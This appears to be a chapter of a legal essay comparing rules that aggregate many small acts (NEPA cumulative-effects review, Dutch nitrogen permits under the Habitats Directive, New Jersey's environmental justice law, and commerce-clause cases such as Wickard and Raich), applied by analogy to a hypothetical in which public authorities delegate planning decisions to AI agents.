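The Court did not require an agency to study mines that companies were only considering. If a company later proposed one, its impact statement would treat the earlier mines as part of the existing environment. An agency could also approve one pending mine after studying it separately, then count its effects when it studied the rest. Every mine is therefore counted eventually, but the first ones may already be operating by the time anyone sees the total. Justice Marshall, dissenting in part, objected that a court that can intervene only after a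 formal proposal will often be too late, because by then the agency has made its basic decision and will look for reasons to defend it.

This rule would be of little use in the planning case, because diffuse delegation lacks both of the conditions that could have led to a single study of the coal mines. The authorities never coordinated, so there is no regional plan to abolish human planning. Each authority also decides for itself, in its own year, so no single body has several proposals pending.

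### A definition that came and went

For most of the next half-century, federal rules went further than *Kleppe*. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that oversees NEPA, defined a cumulative impact as a project's own impact added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, stresses that this definition applied "regardless of what agency (Federal or non-Federal) or person undertakes such other actions". An authority applying it to the planning case would have to count the other 750 delegations, no matter who had made them.

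In 2014 the State Department studied the emissions of the proposed Keystone XL oil pipeline together with those of another pipeline, the Alberta Clipper. It estimated that crude from Canada's tar sands produces about 17 per cent more greenhouse gas over its life cycle than average American crude. In 2018 a federal judge set aside Keystone XL's permit, partly because the department had not properly analysed cumulative emissions. NEPA allowed him to order a better study but not to rule that the emissions were too high.

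The first Trump administration removed the definition in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025 the Council withdrew all its NEPA rules, effective that April, and it made the withdrawal final in January 2026, according to O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Latham & Watkins. In its guidance to agencies, the Council pointed out that the relevant section of NEPA never uses the term "cumulative effects". Paterson maintains that the statute still imposes the duty without the rules. A court would still have to confirm this, and the Supreme Court has made that less likely.

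### A railway in Utah

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a federal board's approval of an 88-mile railway to connect the oil fields of Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network. The board's impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages but did not examine in detail the extra drilling in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway would make possible. An appeals court set aside the approval for that reason.

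On 29 May 2025 all eight participating justices voted to reverse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the majority held that an agency need not study projects separate in time or place from the one it is reviewing, even if they are foreseeable and would not happen without it. The majority also held that courts must respect an agency's reasonable decision about how far its study should extend. Three justices agreed with the result on a narrower ground. They reasoned that the board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of the oil it would carry, so a study of that oil could not have changed its decision.

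The Court opens its opinion, reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, by calling NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". It thought that people who object to a project should use the political process instead of asking judges for ever longer studies. The board had approved the railway in December 2021, and more than three years later construction had not started.

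Paterson's main criticism is that an agency's legal powers now determine what it has to disclose. Before the ruling, an agency asked whether its action would foreseeably lead to an effect. Now it can ask whether it regulates the activity that produces the effect, and leave the effect out if it doesn't. This criticism is especially strong for diffuse delegation. In the planning case, no local authority has power over the other 750, so under a delegation law copied from *Seven County*, each could leave the others out of its study and truthfully report that its own delegation alone makes no difference.

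The ruling did not settle whether agencies must still analyze cumulative effects. It concerned other projects that the railway would bring about, not the addition of a project's pollution to pollution that already exists. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) confirms that the Court did not specifically address the latter. The Congressional Research Service describes the ruling as a "potential departure" from the older practice, but one that is "not a given". Kranz and Perls (2025) are more pessimistic in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, where they argue that the Court's emphasis on the proposed project suggests NEPA may not require cumulative analysis at all. They also doubt the Court's assurance that other agencies will review the separate projects, since more and more projects may be exempt from review.

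Agencies also remain responsible for some distant effects of their own projects, such as pollution that flows many miles down a river. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) notes an exception for projects so interrelated and close in time and place that they amount to a single project within the agency's authority.

### What the lower courts have done since

Agencies have won most of the cases decided under the new ruling. WilmerHale reviewed dozens of decisions from its first year and found that agencies prevailed in more than 80 per cent. In slides for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Impact Assessment, Danko, a lawyer who tracks NEPA cases, counts 13 federal appeals decisions between the ruling and the end of 2025. Agencies won 12 outright and part of the other. They had also won every appeal decided in 2026 by the time the slides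 appeared. *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that only three courts had cancelled an agency's action between the ruling and March 2026.

Agencies also did well before the ruling, so it cannot explain all of these victories. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, puts the agencies' success rate on appeal at 71 per cent for the whole of 2025, including the months before May.

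Two cases about gas pipelines show how much the treatment of neighbouring projects has changed. The D.C. Circuit (2014), a federal appeals court, agreed with environmental groups that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission should not have reviewed about 40 miles of new pipeline separately from three connected projects by the same company, and sent the matter back to the commission. O'Connor and colleagues recount that after *Seven County*, another appeals court let the commission leave previously approved compressor replacements out of its review of a pipeline expansion. In June 2026 the commission went further and cut back its cumulative reviews generally. Anchondo and Farah (2026), in *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*, report that the commission's head described this as a response to the Supreme Court.

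Agencies still sometimes lose cases over cumulative effects. WilmerHale warns that an agency may lose if it ignores an obviously adjacent project or skips the analysis, although the firm expects this risk to decline as courts apply the newer, looser procedures. Judges also still object when an agency divides one project into pieces. Lowenstein Sandler's *NEPA Deference Under Seven County Has Its Limits* (2026) describes a dispute over the redesign of a public golf course in Washington. The government had split the work into two projects, each small enough to qualify for an exemption. On 26 October 2026 a federal court held that this was probably unlawful and temporarily stopped the work.

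The golf course resembles the case of the woman who splits her cash into three deposits, because in both someone divides a single plan to avoid a rule. American judges are still willing to treat the parts of such a plan as a whole, but they have become much less willing to add up the acts of unrelated people.

### The European duty to refuse

Article 6(3) of the Habitats Directive protects the sites in Natura 2000, the EU's network of nature reserves. If a plan or project is likely to have a significant effect on a site, alone or "in combination with other plans or projects", the authorities must assess it. They may approve it only if they are certain that it will not harm the integrity of the site. In a 2004 case about cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, the European Court of Justice interpreted this to mean that no reasonable scientific doubt may remain.

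An American court that is unsure about an agency's study will therefore usually defer to the agency, whereas a European authority that is unsure about a project's effects must refuse it. Under Article 6(4), the authority can still approve the project if no alternative exists, the project serves an overriding public interest and the government compensates for the damage.

In the Netherlands, this rule was difficult to apply to a very large number of very small contributions. Nitrogen from manure, traffic and industry settles on heaths and bogs, where it feeds grasses that crowd out rarer plants. For each type of habitat, ecologists estimate a critical load, the yearly deposit above which the habitat's quality may suffer. They measure it in moles of nitrogen (14 grams each) per hectare per year. Many Dutch sites were already above their critical loads when the government introduced a national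 nitrogen programme in 2015.

The programme assumed that national measures would reduce nitrogen and restore the sites, and it let new activities use part of the expected improvement before it had occurred. It treated each activity according to the largest nitrogen deposit the activity would cause on any single site.

- At 0.05 mol per hectare per year or less, the activity needed no permit.
- Between 0.05 and 1 mol, it still needed no permit, though its operator might have to notify the authorities.
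- Above 1 mol, it needed a permit.

The programme tracked the total. When small activities had used 95 per cent of the room reserved for them at a site, the limit fell automatically from 1 mol to 0.05 mol.

Suppose a bog has a critical load of 700 mol per hectare and already receives 1,500. A farm that adds 0.9 mol (less than 13 grams) per hectare increases the deposit by 0.06 per cent. No ecologist could detect the difference, but a thousand such farms would add 900 mol, more than the bog can tolerate from all sources.

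Environmental groups challenged the programme, and in November 2018 the European Court of Justice answered questions from the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The European court accepted that a government may assess a whole programme in advance and exempt deposits below a threshold. But the assessment must leave no reasonable scientific doubt that each exempted project is harmless to the site. The authorities may rely on the benefits of future measures only if those benefits are certain at the time of the assessment. The court added that where a site is already in poor condition, the authorities necessarily have little room to approve anything that could make it worse.

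On 29 May 2019 the Council of State held that the Dutch programme failed this test, because it had allowed new deposits by counting on improvements that might never happen. Authorities could no longer issue permits under the programme, and about 18,000 building, road and farm projects stalled, according to press reports at the time. The ruling also ended the exemption for small deposits, so farmers who had relied on it now needed permits.

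A project that deposits a tiny amount of nitrogen can still be approved. In November 2022 the Council of State struck down a later exemption for construction work, in a case about Porthos, a project to store carbon dioxide under the North Sea. But in August 2023 it let Porthos go ahead, after an individual assessment found that the small, temporary deposits from construction would not harm the protected sites. A developer can also offset a project's nitrogen, for example by buying out a farm that then closes.

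The dispute has since moved to how small a deposit is worth calculating. Dutch authorities use software that rounds its results to two decimal places, so a deposit counts from 0.005 mol upwards. In 2025 the government proposed raising this floor to 1 mol, 200 times as high, because a model cannot reliably trace smaller deposits to a single source. That is a reasonable point about measurement, but smaller deposits can still do harm in combination, as the thousand farms around the bog illustrate. Such a floor must still satisfy the 2018 judgment, and it is much easier to defend if total deposition is demonstrably falling for other reasons.

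### Refusing the 751st authority

The Habitats Directive is a real example of the reasoning that the planning case requires. An AI agent that lawfully decided permits for a Dutch province would have to refuse a farm's extra deposit of 0.9 mol if it could not exclude harm to an overloaded bog. The same deposit might be lawful beside a healthy bog. The agent would treat a small act as part of an unlawful total because the statute specifies which effects to add together.

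If a legislature copied this rule for delegation, an authority would need approval to hand over its planning decisions to AI. Because the state already has too few planners, the 751st request would fail unless the authority kept its own planners or persuaded another authority to rehire some. Such an exchange would keep the shortage from growing but would not end it.

Such a rule would also share the main unfairness of the Dutch rule, a problem that *Delimitis* avoids. It would stop the newest applicant but leave the first 750 authorities alone. A legislature that wanted to bring back human planners would have to impose requirements on those earlier authorities too, just as a government must impose them on existing farms if it wants a bog to recover.

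### Smuha's proposal to borrow from environmental law

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha proposes using tools of environmental law against AI's harm to society. She distinguishes harm to individuals and to groups from harm to interests that everyone shares, such as democracy and the rule of law. European law relies heavily on individuals to complain. But people may not know that an AI system has affected them, and even if they do, each person's injury may be too small for a court to consider, however serious the harm to society. Environmental law faced a similar difficulty with pollution that damages everyone a little.

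Smuha recommends requiring developers and users of AI to carry out impact assessments on which the public can comment. Public bodies would independently monitor AI's effects on society and publish what they find. Citizens would have rights to information, to take part in decisions, and to go to court without first proving an individual injury.

Later research partly supports her diagnosis. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic papers and concluded that such risks tend to be cumulative and rarely have a single source. They suggest that providers should bear responsibility for potential harm to society. But the review summarizes what other writers have said and does not assess whether the risks are plausible, so it is evidence of a widely shared worry more than of the harm itself.

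Smuha's tools mostly create duties to study and disclose. In the planning case, public monitoring would have revealed the falling number of planners well before the 701st delegation, which might have been enough to make the legislature act. An assessment by each authority would probably have achieved less, because the 751st authority could have published a thorough report on the shortage and still lawfully delegated its decisions. The American experience since 2020 also shows how easily a government can withdraw a duty to add up effects if the duty rests on regulations instead of a statute.

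### No unit and no critical load

The larger obstacle to copying environmental law is measurement. Nitrogen from a pig farm is chemically the same as nitrogen from a motorway, so officials can add the two together. They can estimate where it will land and compare the total with a particular habitat's critical load, the amount it can tolerate. Human control over institutions has no comparable unit, and nobody has established a critical load for its loss.

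Delegations are also much less alike than deposits. An authority that lets an agent decide on garden sheds gives up less than one that lets it decide where to build a hospital, but it is not obvious how many decisions about sheds should count as much as one about a hospital. It is also unclear whether a delegation counts in full if a planner reads every decision and almost never changes one. The planning case avoids these problems only because it gives the state an invented limit of 700.

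Environmental law shows that a measure need not be perfect. Dutch courts have used critical loads for years, although these are estimates that ecologists revise. A legislature could choose an observable proxy for control, such as the number of trained planners still employed or the time an authority would need to resume making its own decisions. Its choice would be open to challenge, and organisations might satisfy the measure without preserving any real ability to decide, for example by employing planners who have not handled an application in years. But without such a measure, an official under a duty to refuse would either refuse every delegation for lack of certainty or approve whatever seemed small.

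The table lists the answers to the five questions under each law. Neither law as it stands lets a law-following AI refuse the 751st request, because losing the capacity to plan without AI is not in itself an environmental effect.

| Question | NEPA's duty to study | The Habitats Directive's duty to refuse | If copied for delegation to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | Federal agencies | National and local authorities that approve plans and projects | A public body that must approve each delegation |
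| What does it add up? | The project's effects and, until 2025, those of other past, present and foreseeable actions; agencies now have wide discretion | The effects of the project and of other plans and projects on one protected site | The authorities in the state that still employ enough trained planners |
| At what level does the total become unlawful? | At no level; significant effects only make a study necessary | When the authority cannot exclude harm to the site's integrity | When fewer than a fixed number, such as 300, remain |
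| What makes one act count? | It is a federal action whose effects may be significant | It is likely to affect the site significantly, alone or in combination | It would take or keep the number of staffed authorities below the minimum |
| What must the contributor then do? | The agency publishes its study and may then approve the project | The authority refuses, unless the exception for overriding public interest applies | The authority keeps its planners, secures an equal gain elsewhere or does not delegate |

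## Permit denials under New Jersey's environmental justice law

New Jersey's Environmental Justice Law of 2020 requires officials to refuse some permits because of existing pollution, whereas federal environmental review only requires agencies to study it. The law also combines burdens that have no common unit, such as smog, scrapyards and unemployment. This is relevant to delegation to AI because human control over institutions has no common unit either.

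The state legislature found that low-income communities and communities of colour had received more than their share of polluting facilities. It ordered the Department of Environmental Protection to write detailed rules, which took effect on 17 April 2023. *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules* (Antzoulis, 2026) describes the law as the first state statute to establish a formal environmental justice programme.

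### Which facilities and which communities

The law applies when a company or public body needs an environmental permit for a facility on a fixed list. The list in the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Definitions* includes major sources of air pollution, incinerators, landfills, scrap metal yards, large recycling plants and sewage works that treat more than 50 million gallons a day. A warehouse is not on the list, even if it attracts hundreds of diesel trucks, unless it is also a major source of air pollution.

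The facility must also be in an overburdened community. This is a census block group, a small area that the Census Bureau uses for its statistics, that meets any one of three criteria:

- at least 35 per cent of households have low incomes, meaning no more than twice the official poverty threshold;
- at least 40 per cent of residents identify as minority or as members of a state-recognised tribal community;
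- at least 40 per cent of households have no adult who speaks English "very well".

These criteria describe residents, not pollution, so a community with clean air can still count as overburdened. The department measures pollution and other burdens separately.

### Counting the stressors

The department counts 26 "stressors". Some are direct measures of pollution, such as ozone, while others are conditions that may affect health, such as a lack of trees. NJDEP's *EJMAP* (2022), a technical guide that the department issued with its draft rules, explains the calculation.

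1. For each stressor, the department finds the median value among block groups that are not overburdened, once for the county and once for the whole state. It uses the lower of the two medians.
2. If the overburdened community has a higher value, the stressor is "adverse" and counts as one. Otherwise it counts as zero.
3. The department adds up the adverse stressors to get the community's total, which can be at most 26.
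4. It compares this total with the median total for block groups that are not overburdened, again using the lower of the county and state figures.

In the 2022 figures, the limit was 10 in Ocean County and 13 in Essex County, which includes Newark. In the department's example, an overburdened community in Ocean County is over the limit with a total of 11 but not with a total of 9.

Suppose a company wants to open a scrapyard in Ocean County, and its trucks would push heavy traffic in the community above the median. If the community starts with a total of 9 and nothing else changes, the yard raises the total to 10. That equals the limit but does not exceed it, so the law does not require the department to refuse the permit. If the community starts at 10, the yard raises the total to 11, and the department must refuse the permit unless an exception applies. In Essex County, a total of 11 would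 still be below the limit.

If the community's total is already 11, the department must refuse a new facility that cannot avoid contributing to at least one adverse stressor, even if the total would not rise, again unless an exception applies.

The count is crude because a stressor slightly above the median counts as much as one far above it. A factory could worsen five adverse stressors in an Ocean County community with a total of 9, and the total would stay at 9. The law would not require the department to deny that factory a permit, although the factory might do more damage than the scrapyard.

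Communities that the law does not class as overburdened can also carry heavy burdens. In Hudson County, the median total for such block groups was 17, but the limit was 13 because the department used the lower state figure. A typical block group of this kind was therefore well over the limit, yet a new incinerator there would not be refused under this law, because the residents met none of the three criteria.

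These figures may have changed. Antzoulis reports that the department updated its data on 31 March 2026 and told applicants to use the new version.

### The hearing and the decision

Before the department will treat an application as complete, the applicant must prepare an environmental justice impact statement describing the community's existing stressors, those the facility would add, and how the applicant proposes to avoid adding them. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Requirements for permit applicants* (2023), the applicant must send the statement to the department and the municipality at least 60 days before holding a public hearing in the community. The department waits at least 45 days after the hearing before it decides. The usual deadlines for deciding a permit stop running until this process ends, according to slides by NJDEP (2025).

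The department must deny a permit for a new facility that, together with the community's other stressors, would "cause or contribute to" adverse cumulative stressors higher than those in the comparison area. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Avoidance of disproportionate impact* allows a facility in a community already above that level to proceed if its control measures prevent it from contributing to any adverse stressor. Otherwise, the applicant can avoid denial only by proving that the facility serves a compelling public interest in that community.

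This second exception applies only if the facility primarily meets an essential environmental, health or safety need of the residents and there is no other reasonable way to meet it. A project that stopped sewers from overflowing into the community might qualify. The department does not consider jobs or tax revenue, so a scrapyard would not qualify by promising to hire 50 residents. A facility that qualifies must still accept conditions.

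The department cannot use this law to refuse the expansion of an existing facility or the renewal of a major air pollution permit. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Department decision* allows it only to impose conditions. If the owner of an expanding facility cannot avoid adding to the community's burden, it must propose feasible measures elsewhere in the community, including measures against stressors that the facility does not affect. An expanding factory might therefore have to plant trees in a neighbourhood that lacks them.

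It is not clear whether the department has ever refused a permit under this rule. Neither Antzoulis nor the appeals court that reviewed the rules in January 2026 mentions a refusal, but neither set out to list the department's decisions. Even a full list would miss any company that read the rules and decided not to apply.

The department approved a backup power plant for the Passaic Valley Sewerage Commission's treatment works in Newark, subject to special conditions. If the plant counted as an expansion of the existing works, the department could not have used this law to refuse it, so the approval is weak evidence of how strictly the department would treat a new facility.

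### The challenge from scrap and construction interests

Two groups challenged the 2023 rules in court: the New Jersey chapter of the Institute of Scrap Recycling Industries, which represents more than fifty recycling businesses, and the Engineers Labor Employer Cooperative, which is linked to a union of construction equipment operators. On 5 January 2026 the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court, rejected all their arguments in its decision *In the Matter of the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (2026).

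Several of the challengers' arguments concerned the count. One was that using medians would compare crowded cities with pristine rural areas. The judges replied that the statute gave the department wide discretion over the comparison, and that the department had combined state and county figures because neither worked fairly alone.

The scrap dealers also complained of double counting, because a scrapyard counts as a stressor just by existing and may add others through its traffic or pollution. In the Ocean County example, a yard that pushed both scrap metal sites and heavy traffic above their medians would raise a total from 9 to 11, over the limit. The judges answered that the legislature itself had listed scrapyards as stressors.

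Another objection was that the department counts unemployment against a community but ignores the jobs that a new facility would bring. The department replied that it could not easily measure or enforce promises of local hiring, and that a facility might not employ its neighbours. The judges found this reasonable. The department is right about enforcement, but its approach is still odd, because unemployment can help put a community over the limit and so prevent an employer from opening there.

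The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July 2026 to review the case. Antzoulis explains that the parties' briefs were due by the end of September and briefs from outside groups on 5 October, and that the rules remain in force meanwhile. The court will consider four parts of the rules:

- their application to facilities in unpopulated areas that border an overburdened community;
- the definition of a new facility, which includes one that operated for years without a required permit;
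- a standard that makes new or expanded major air polluters use the most effective controls without regard to cost;
- the department's use of an online map and technical guide that it issued without formal rulemaking.

The rest of the rules will stand whatever the court decides. The statute itself imposes the duty to refuse permits, so that duty would remain even if the challengers won on every point. The challengers have also asked the court to reconsider how far judges should defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

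Some supporters of the law dislike that deference too. *Detaching Agency Deference*, an article on the Vermont Law Review's website, proposes that future statutes define "compelling public interest" themselves and require stricter review by courts. The concern is reasonable, because judges who defer to the department's narrow reading of the exception might also defer to a broad reading later.

### Refusing a lawful newcomer

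The New Jersey rule is unusual in that a facility can meet every ordinary pollution standard and still be impossible to approve because of what others have already built nearby. The department does not have to prove that the facility alone would make anyone ill. Unlike *Delimitis*, which exempts a small brewery, the rule does not exempt small contributors. Once a community is over the limit, the definition of a disproportionate impact sets no minimum size for a contribution to an adverse stressor.

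The total also includes conditions that no polluter caused, such as poor schooling and a lack of parks. The department told critics that it did not intend its stressors to be directly attributable to the facilities it regulates. It uses them to describe the burden a community already bears. A court in a nuisance case would expect the harm to come from the defendants and others like them, but the New Jersey rule allows these conditions to count against a landfill seeking a permit.

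The statute places the duty to refuse on the department. A company may lawfully apply for a permit that the department must refuse. A law-following AI could therefore help the company prepare an honest application for such a permit, but an AI agent that decided permits for the department would have to reject it. The company's AI would also have to refuse if the company asked it to arrange construction without the permit.

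### Do late arrivals pay for earlier ones?

Suppose one company lawfully opened a scrapyard in an overburdened community in 2010, and another applies to open an identical one there today, when the total is over the limit. The first may keep operating, but the second cannot open if it would contribute to any adverse stressor. The result would be the same if the older yard were dirtier, and the rule would then protect it from a cleaner competitor. The newcomer can fairly complain that it is being refused a permit because of a problem that others created.

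The legislature's answer starts with the residents, who have to live with all the pollution regardless of which facility arrived first. It described the concentration of polluting sites in their communities as a historical injustice and declared that no community should bear a disproportionate share of the harm that accompanies the state's economic growth. If every new facility could excuse itself by pointing to those already there, the most polluted communities would have the least protection. The owners of the dye works in *Crossley v Lightowler* offered a similar excuse, and it failed.

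Treating the two yards differently also makes practical sense. The older owner has already invested in its site, while the newcomer can check the public map before spending much money and can build somewhere else, so the rule denies it only that location. The department can still impose conditions on existing facilities when they expand or, if they are major air polluters, when they renew their permits. If an owner changes the type of operation in a way that adds to any stressor, the facility counts as new and the department can refuse the permit.

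I find this reply convincing for scrapyards but less so for the planning case. The 751st authority cannot move to a state that still has enough planners. If a regulator refused its request, its residents would have to keep paying for human planning while the other 750 authorities saved money. The authority might have waited because it was more cautious than the others.

A legislature could reduce this unfairness by making every approval to delegate expire after five years. If the renewals were spread evenly, 150 of the 750 authorities would have to apply each year. The state has 250 authorities with planners and needs 300, so a regulator could end the shortage by requiring 50 of the first 150 applicants to rehire their planners. Those 50 could keep using AI agents for their first decisions. The regulator could spread the burden by making the other delegating authorities contribute to the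 cost.

### Counting lost control without a common unit

New Jersey's method could be adapted to measure human control over planning without weighing minor decisions, such as those about garden sheds, against major ones, such as those about hospitals. A legislature could choose ten indicators, such as the number of trained planners, the share of decisions they still make themselves and the time they would need to take over the rest. A regulator would then count how many indicators had fallen below an acceptable level. This measure would be as crude as New Jersey's, but anyone could check it.

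The legislature should not copy the comparison with other places, though. The department expects its medians to improve as pollution falls across New Jersey, which would gradually make the test stricter. Delegation would probably make it looser. If a typical authority had ten trained planners and every authority cut its staff to four, the median would fall to four and no authority would look unusual. Cardinal's limits for pharmacies had the same weakness. Comparing each authority with a fixed level, perhaps taken from a year before delegation began, would avoid this problem.

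The New Jersey law currently gives a law-following AI no reason to refuse the 751st request, because an AI agent that decides planning applications is not on the law's list of facilities.

| Question | New Jersey law as it stands | If copied for delegation to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | The department, which must refuse certain permits; applicants must also prepare an impact statement and hold a hearing | A state regulator that must approve each delegation |
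| What does it add up? | The stressors, out of 26, on which a community is worse off than the comparison area | The indicators, out of ten, on which the state's capacity to plan without AI has fallen too low |
| At what level does the total become unlawful? | Above the county or state median total, whichever is lower; the law then bars some new permits but does not make existing facilities unlawful | Above a fixed number of failed indicators, measured against levels from a fixed year |
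| What makes one act count? | A new facility would take the total above the limit or, if it is already above, contribute to any adverse stressor | A new delegation would take the total above the limit or, if it is already above, worsen any failed indicator |
| What must the contributor then do? | Avoid the contribution, prove a compelling public interest or build elsewhere; expansions and renewals can receive only conditions | Keep its planners or not delegate; authorities that delegated earlier accept conditions when their approvals expire |

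## Aggregation in US commerce-clause cases

New Jersey could pass its permit law because an American state has a general power to legislate for its residents, whereas Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists. One of these is the power to regulate commerce "among the several States", so courts must decide when that power covers an act entirely within one state. They often do this by considering the act together with similar acts across the country.

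### Roscoe Filburn's wheat

Filburn kept dairy cattle and poultry on a small farm in Montgomery County, Ohio. He also grew some wheat each year, selling part of it, feeding part to his animals, grinding some into flour for his family and keeping the rest for seed. For the 1941 crop, federal officials allotted him 11.1 acres. He sowed 23, and the extra 11.9 acres produced 239 bushels. He owed a penalty of 49 cents on each of those bushels, or $117.11, and he sued instead of paying it.

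In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), Filburn argued that growing and using wheat on his own farm was a local activity beyond Congress's reach. Justice Jackson, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected this argument. He reasoned that Congress may regulate even a local activity that is not commerce if it has a substantial economic effect on interstate commerce. Farmers who mill their own flour do not buy any, and the amount of wheat that American farmers used at home varied by more than 20 per cent of average production, which was enough to affect the national price. Jackson accepted that Filburn's own effect on demand might be trivial, but held that his contribution, "taken together with that of many others similarly situated, is far from trivial".

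### From a national total to one farm

The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938 was meant to prevent surpluses and shortages of wheat and to support its price. It divided a national total into limits for individual farms.

1. Every year the Secretary of Agriculture set a national acreage for wheat.
2. Officials divided this acreage among the states, then among counties and finally among farms.
3. If the country's supply was going to exceed a normal year's consumption and exports by more than 35 per cent, the Secretary announced compulsory quotas.
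4. Farmers then voted, and the quotas lapsed if more than a third of the voters opposed them. In May 1941, 81 per cent voted in favour.
5. A farmer who exceeded his allotment owed a penalty on the excess, unless he stored it or delivered it to the government.

Filburn could obey this law without knowing anything about the national supply, because officials told him his allotment before he sowed. The $117.11 penalty depended on whether he exceeded that allotment, so he would still have owed it if his neighbours had all sown less than theirs and the county had stayed within its share.

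In a 1941 amendment, Congress also exempted farms with 15 acres of wheat or less from the quotas, so Filburn would have owed nothing if he had planted no more than that. Farmers who cooperated with the programme received about $1.16 a bushel in 1941, when the world price was 40 cents, and Jackson doubted that Filburn had lost more from the programme than he gained.

A state legislature could use this method in the planning case, where the state needs enough planners to handle 600,000 applications a year, the workload of 300 authorities. Instead of letting 700 of the 1,000 authorities delegate all their first decisions, the legislature could let each authority delegate 1,400 of its 2,000 and require people to make the other 600. Either way, AI agents would make 1.4 million decisions and people would make 600,000. An agent would only have to count its own authority's applications and stop after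 the 1,400th, much as a bank can check a cap on its loans to one borrower without adding up other banks' lending.

This would also treat early and late authorities alike, whereas the New Jersey and Dutch rules favour the early ones. Its main drawback is that a thousand small planning teams might be less capable than 300 full ones.

### Which acts courts will add together

In *Perez v. United States* (1971), a loan shark who had threatened a New York butcher argued that his business was purely local. Congress had found that loan sharks as a class helped finance organised crime across the country. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction without requiring proof that his own loans had affected interstate commerce. It held that when Congress may regulate a class of activities, courts cannot exempt individual instances as trivial.

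*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) concerned two Californian patients who used home-grown marijuana, as state law allowed. They wanted the Court to consider only people who, like them, grew or used the drug locally for medical reasons and did not sell it. The majority instead treated them as part of the national market that federal drug laws regulate, reasoning that home-grown marijuana could easily enter illegal trade. According to the Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Can't Ban Home Distilling for Home Consumption*, the Court asked only whether Congress had a "rational basis" for believing that such activities, in the aggregate, substantially affect interstate commerce. Congress therefore did not have to prove the total effect, and it had considerable freedom to decide which acts to count together.

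Congress's power to regulate activities based on their aggregate economic effect has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools. The government had argued that guns lead to violent crime, which harms the national economy. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Court struck down a law that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court, although Congress had collected extensive evidence of the economic cost. Without disputing that violence is expensive, the Court objected that almost anything people do affects the economy if enough of them do it, so Congress could use the same argument to regulate marriage or the school curriculum.

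The Court did not rule out aggregating non-economic acts. *Lopez* left room for a rule that is an essential part of a larger regulation of economic activity, if that regulation would fail without it. The majority in *Raich* relied on similar reasoning.

Congress has even more difficulty regulating inaction under the commerce clause. The law in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) required most Americans to have health insurance. Congress had estimated that the unpaid medical bills of uninsured people raised the average family's premiums by more than $1,000 a year. Five justices nevertheless concluded that the commerce clause does not let Congress make people buy a product on the ground that their combined failure to buy it affects the market. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished Filburn, who had been growing wheat. The Court upheld the insurance requirement only under Congress's power to tax.

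### Home distilling and the future of *Raich*

Federal law has banned distilling liquor at home since the 1860s, and the penalties now include up to five years in prison. In July 2024 Judge Mark Pittman, a federal trial judge in Texas, held the ban unconstitutional. The government's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, reproduces his opinion.

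Pittman assumed that home distilling affects interstate commerce in the aggregate, but held that this was not enough because, in his view, a ban on local, non-commercial behaviour must also serve a comprehensive regulation of a market. The main federal alcohol statute requires permits and controls labels, but it does not limit how much distillers produce, as the wheat law did for farmers, and it is not meant to eliminate the trade, as the marijuana ban is. He added that nothing in the text of the distilling ban connected a home still to interstate commerce.

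His second reason is hard to reconcile with *Perez*, because the loan-sharking statute did not require such a connection either. His first reason is more relevant to AI. If other courts accepted it, a federal limit on what people delegate to AI at home would be more likely to be upheld as part of a general statute on AI services than as a separate law.

The appeal did not test either reason. On 10 April 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the ban exceeded Congress's power to tax, and noted that the government had not defended it under the commerce clause. Somin (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, considers the ruling less significant for that reason. Eleven days later the Sixth Circuit upheld the same ban in a case brought by John Ream, who owns a brewpub in Ohio. The court reasoned that stills are easier to hide in homes, so the ban helps the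 government collect the liquor tax.

The *Ream Cert Petition* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Raich*, or at least to hold that the commerce power does not cover "local, noncommercial conduct". The government was still relying on the commerce power in January, judging by the Buckeye Institute's *Supplemental Brief in Ream v U S Department of Treasury* (2026), which argued against that position. By August the government had dropped the argument, according to its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026).

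In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the Fifth Circuit case, the one the government preferred. CBS News expects a ruling by early July 2027 (*Supreme Court to decide legality of federal ban on distilling liquor at home*). The National Law Review's *At a Stand“still* (2026) explains that the dispute is about whether the ban is sufficiently connected to the taxing power. The justices can therefore decide the case without reconsidering *Wickard* or *Raich*. They might still narrow Congress's power to pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers, and *Raich* partly depends on that power.

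### A power to regulate and a duty to refrain

In all these cases the courts added up small acts to decide whether Congress had the power to pass a statute. Adding them up did not make any of the acts wrongful. When Filburn sowed his wheat, the penalty was 15 cents a bushel and applied only to excess wheat he marketed, including wheat he fed to animals he meant to sell. He would have owed nothing on wheat his family baked into bread. In May 1941, shortly before the harvest, Congress raised the penalty to 49 cents and extended it to all the excess wheat he threshed, unless he stored it or gave it to the government. The family's bread had the same effect on the national market before and after the change. Congress later stopped applying wheat quotas, so a farmer can now sow 23 acres without penalty, although *Wickard* is still good law.

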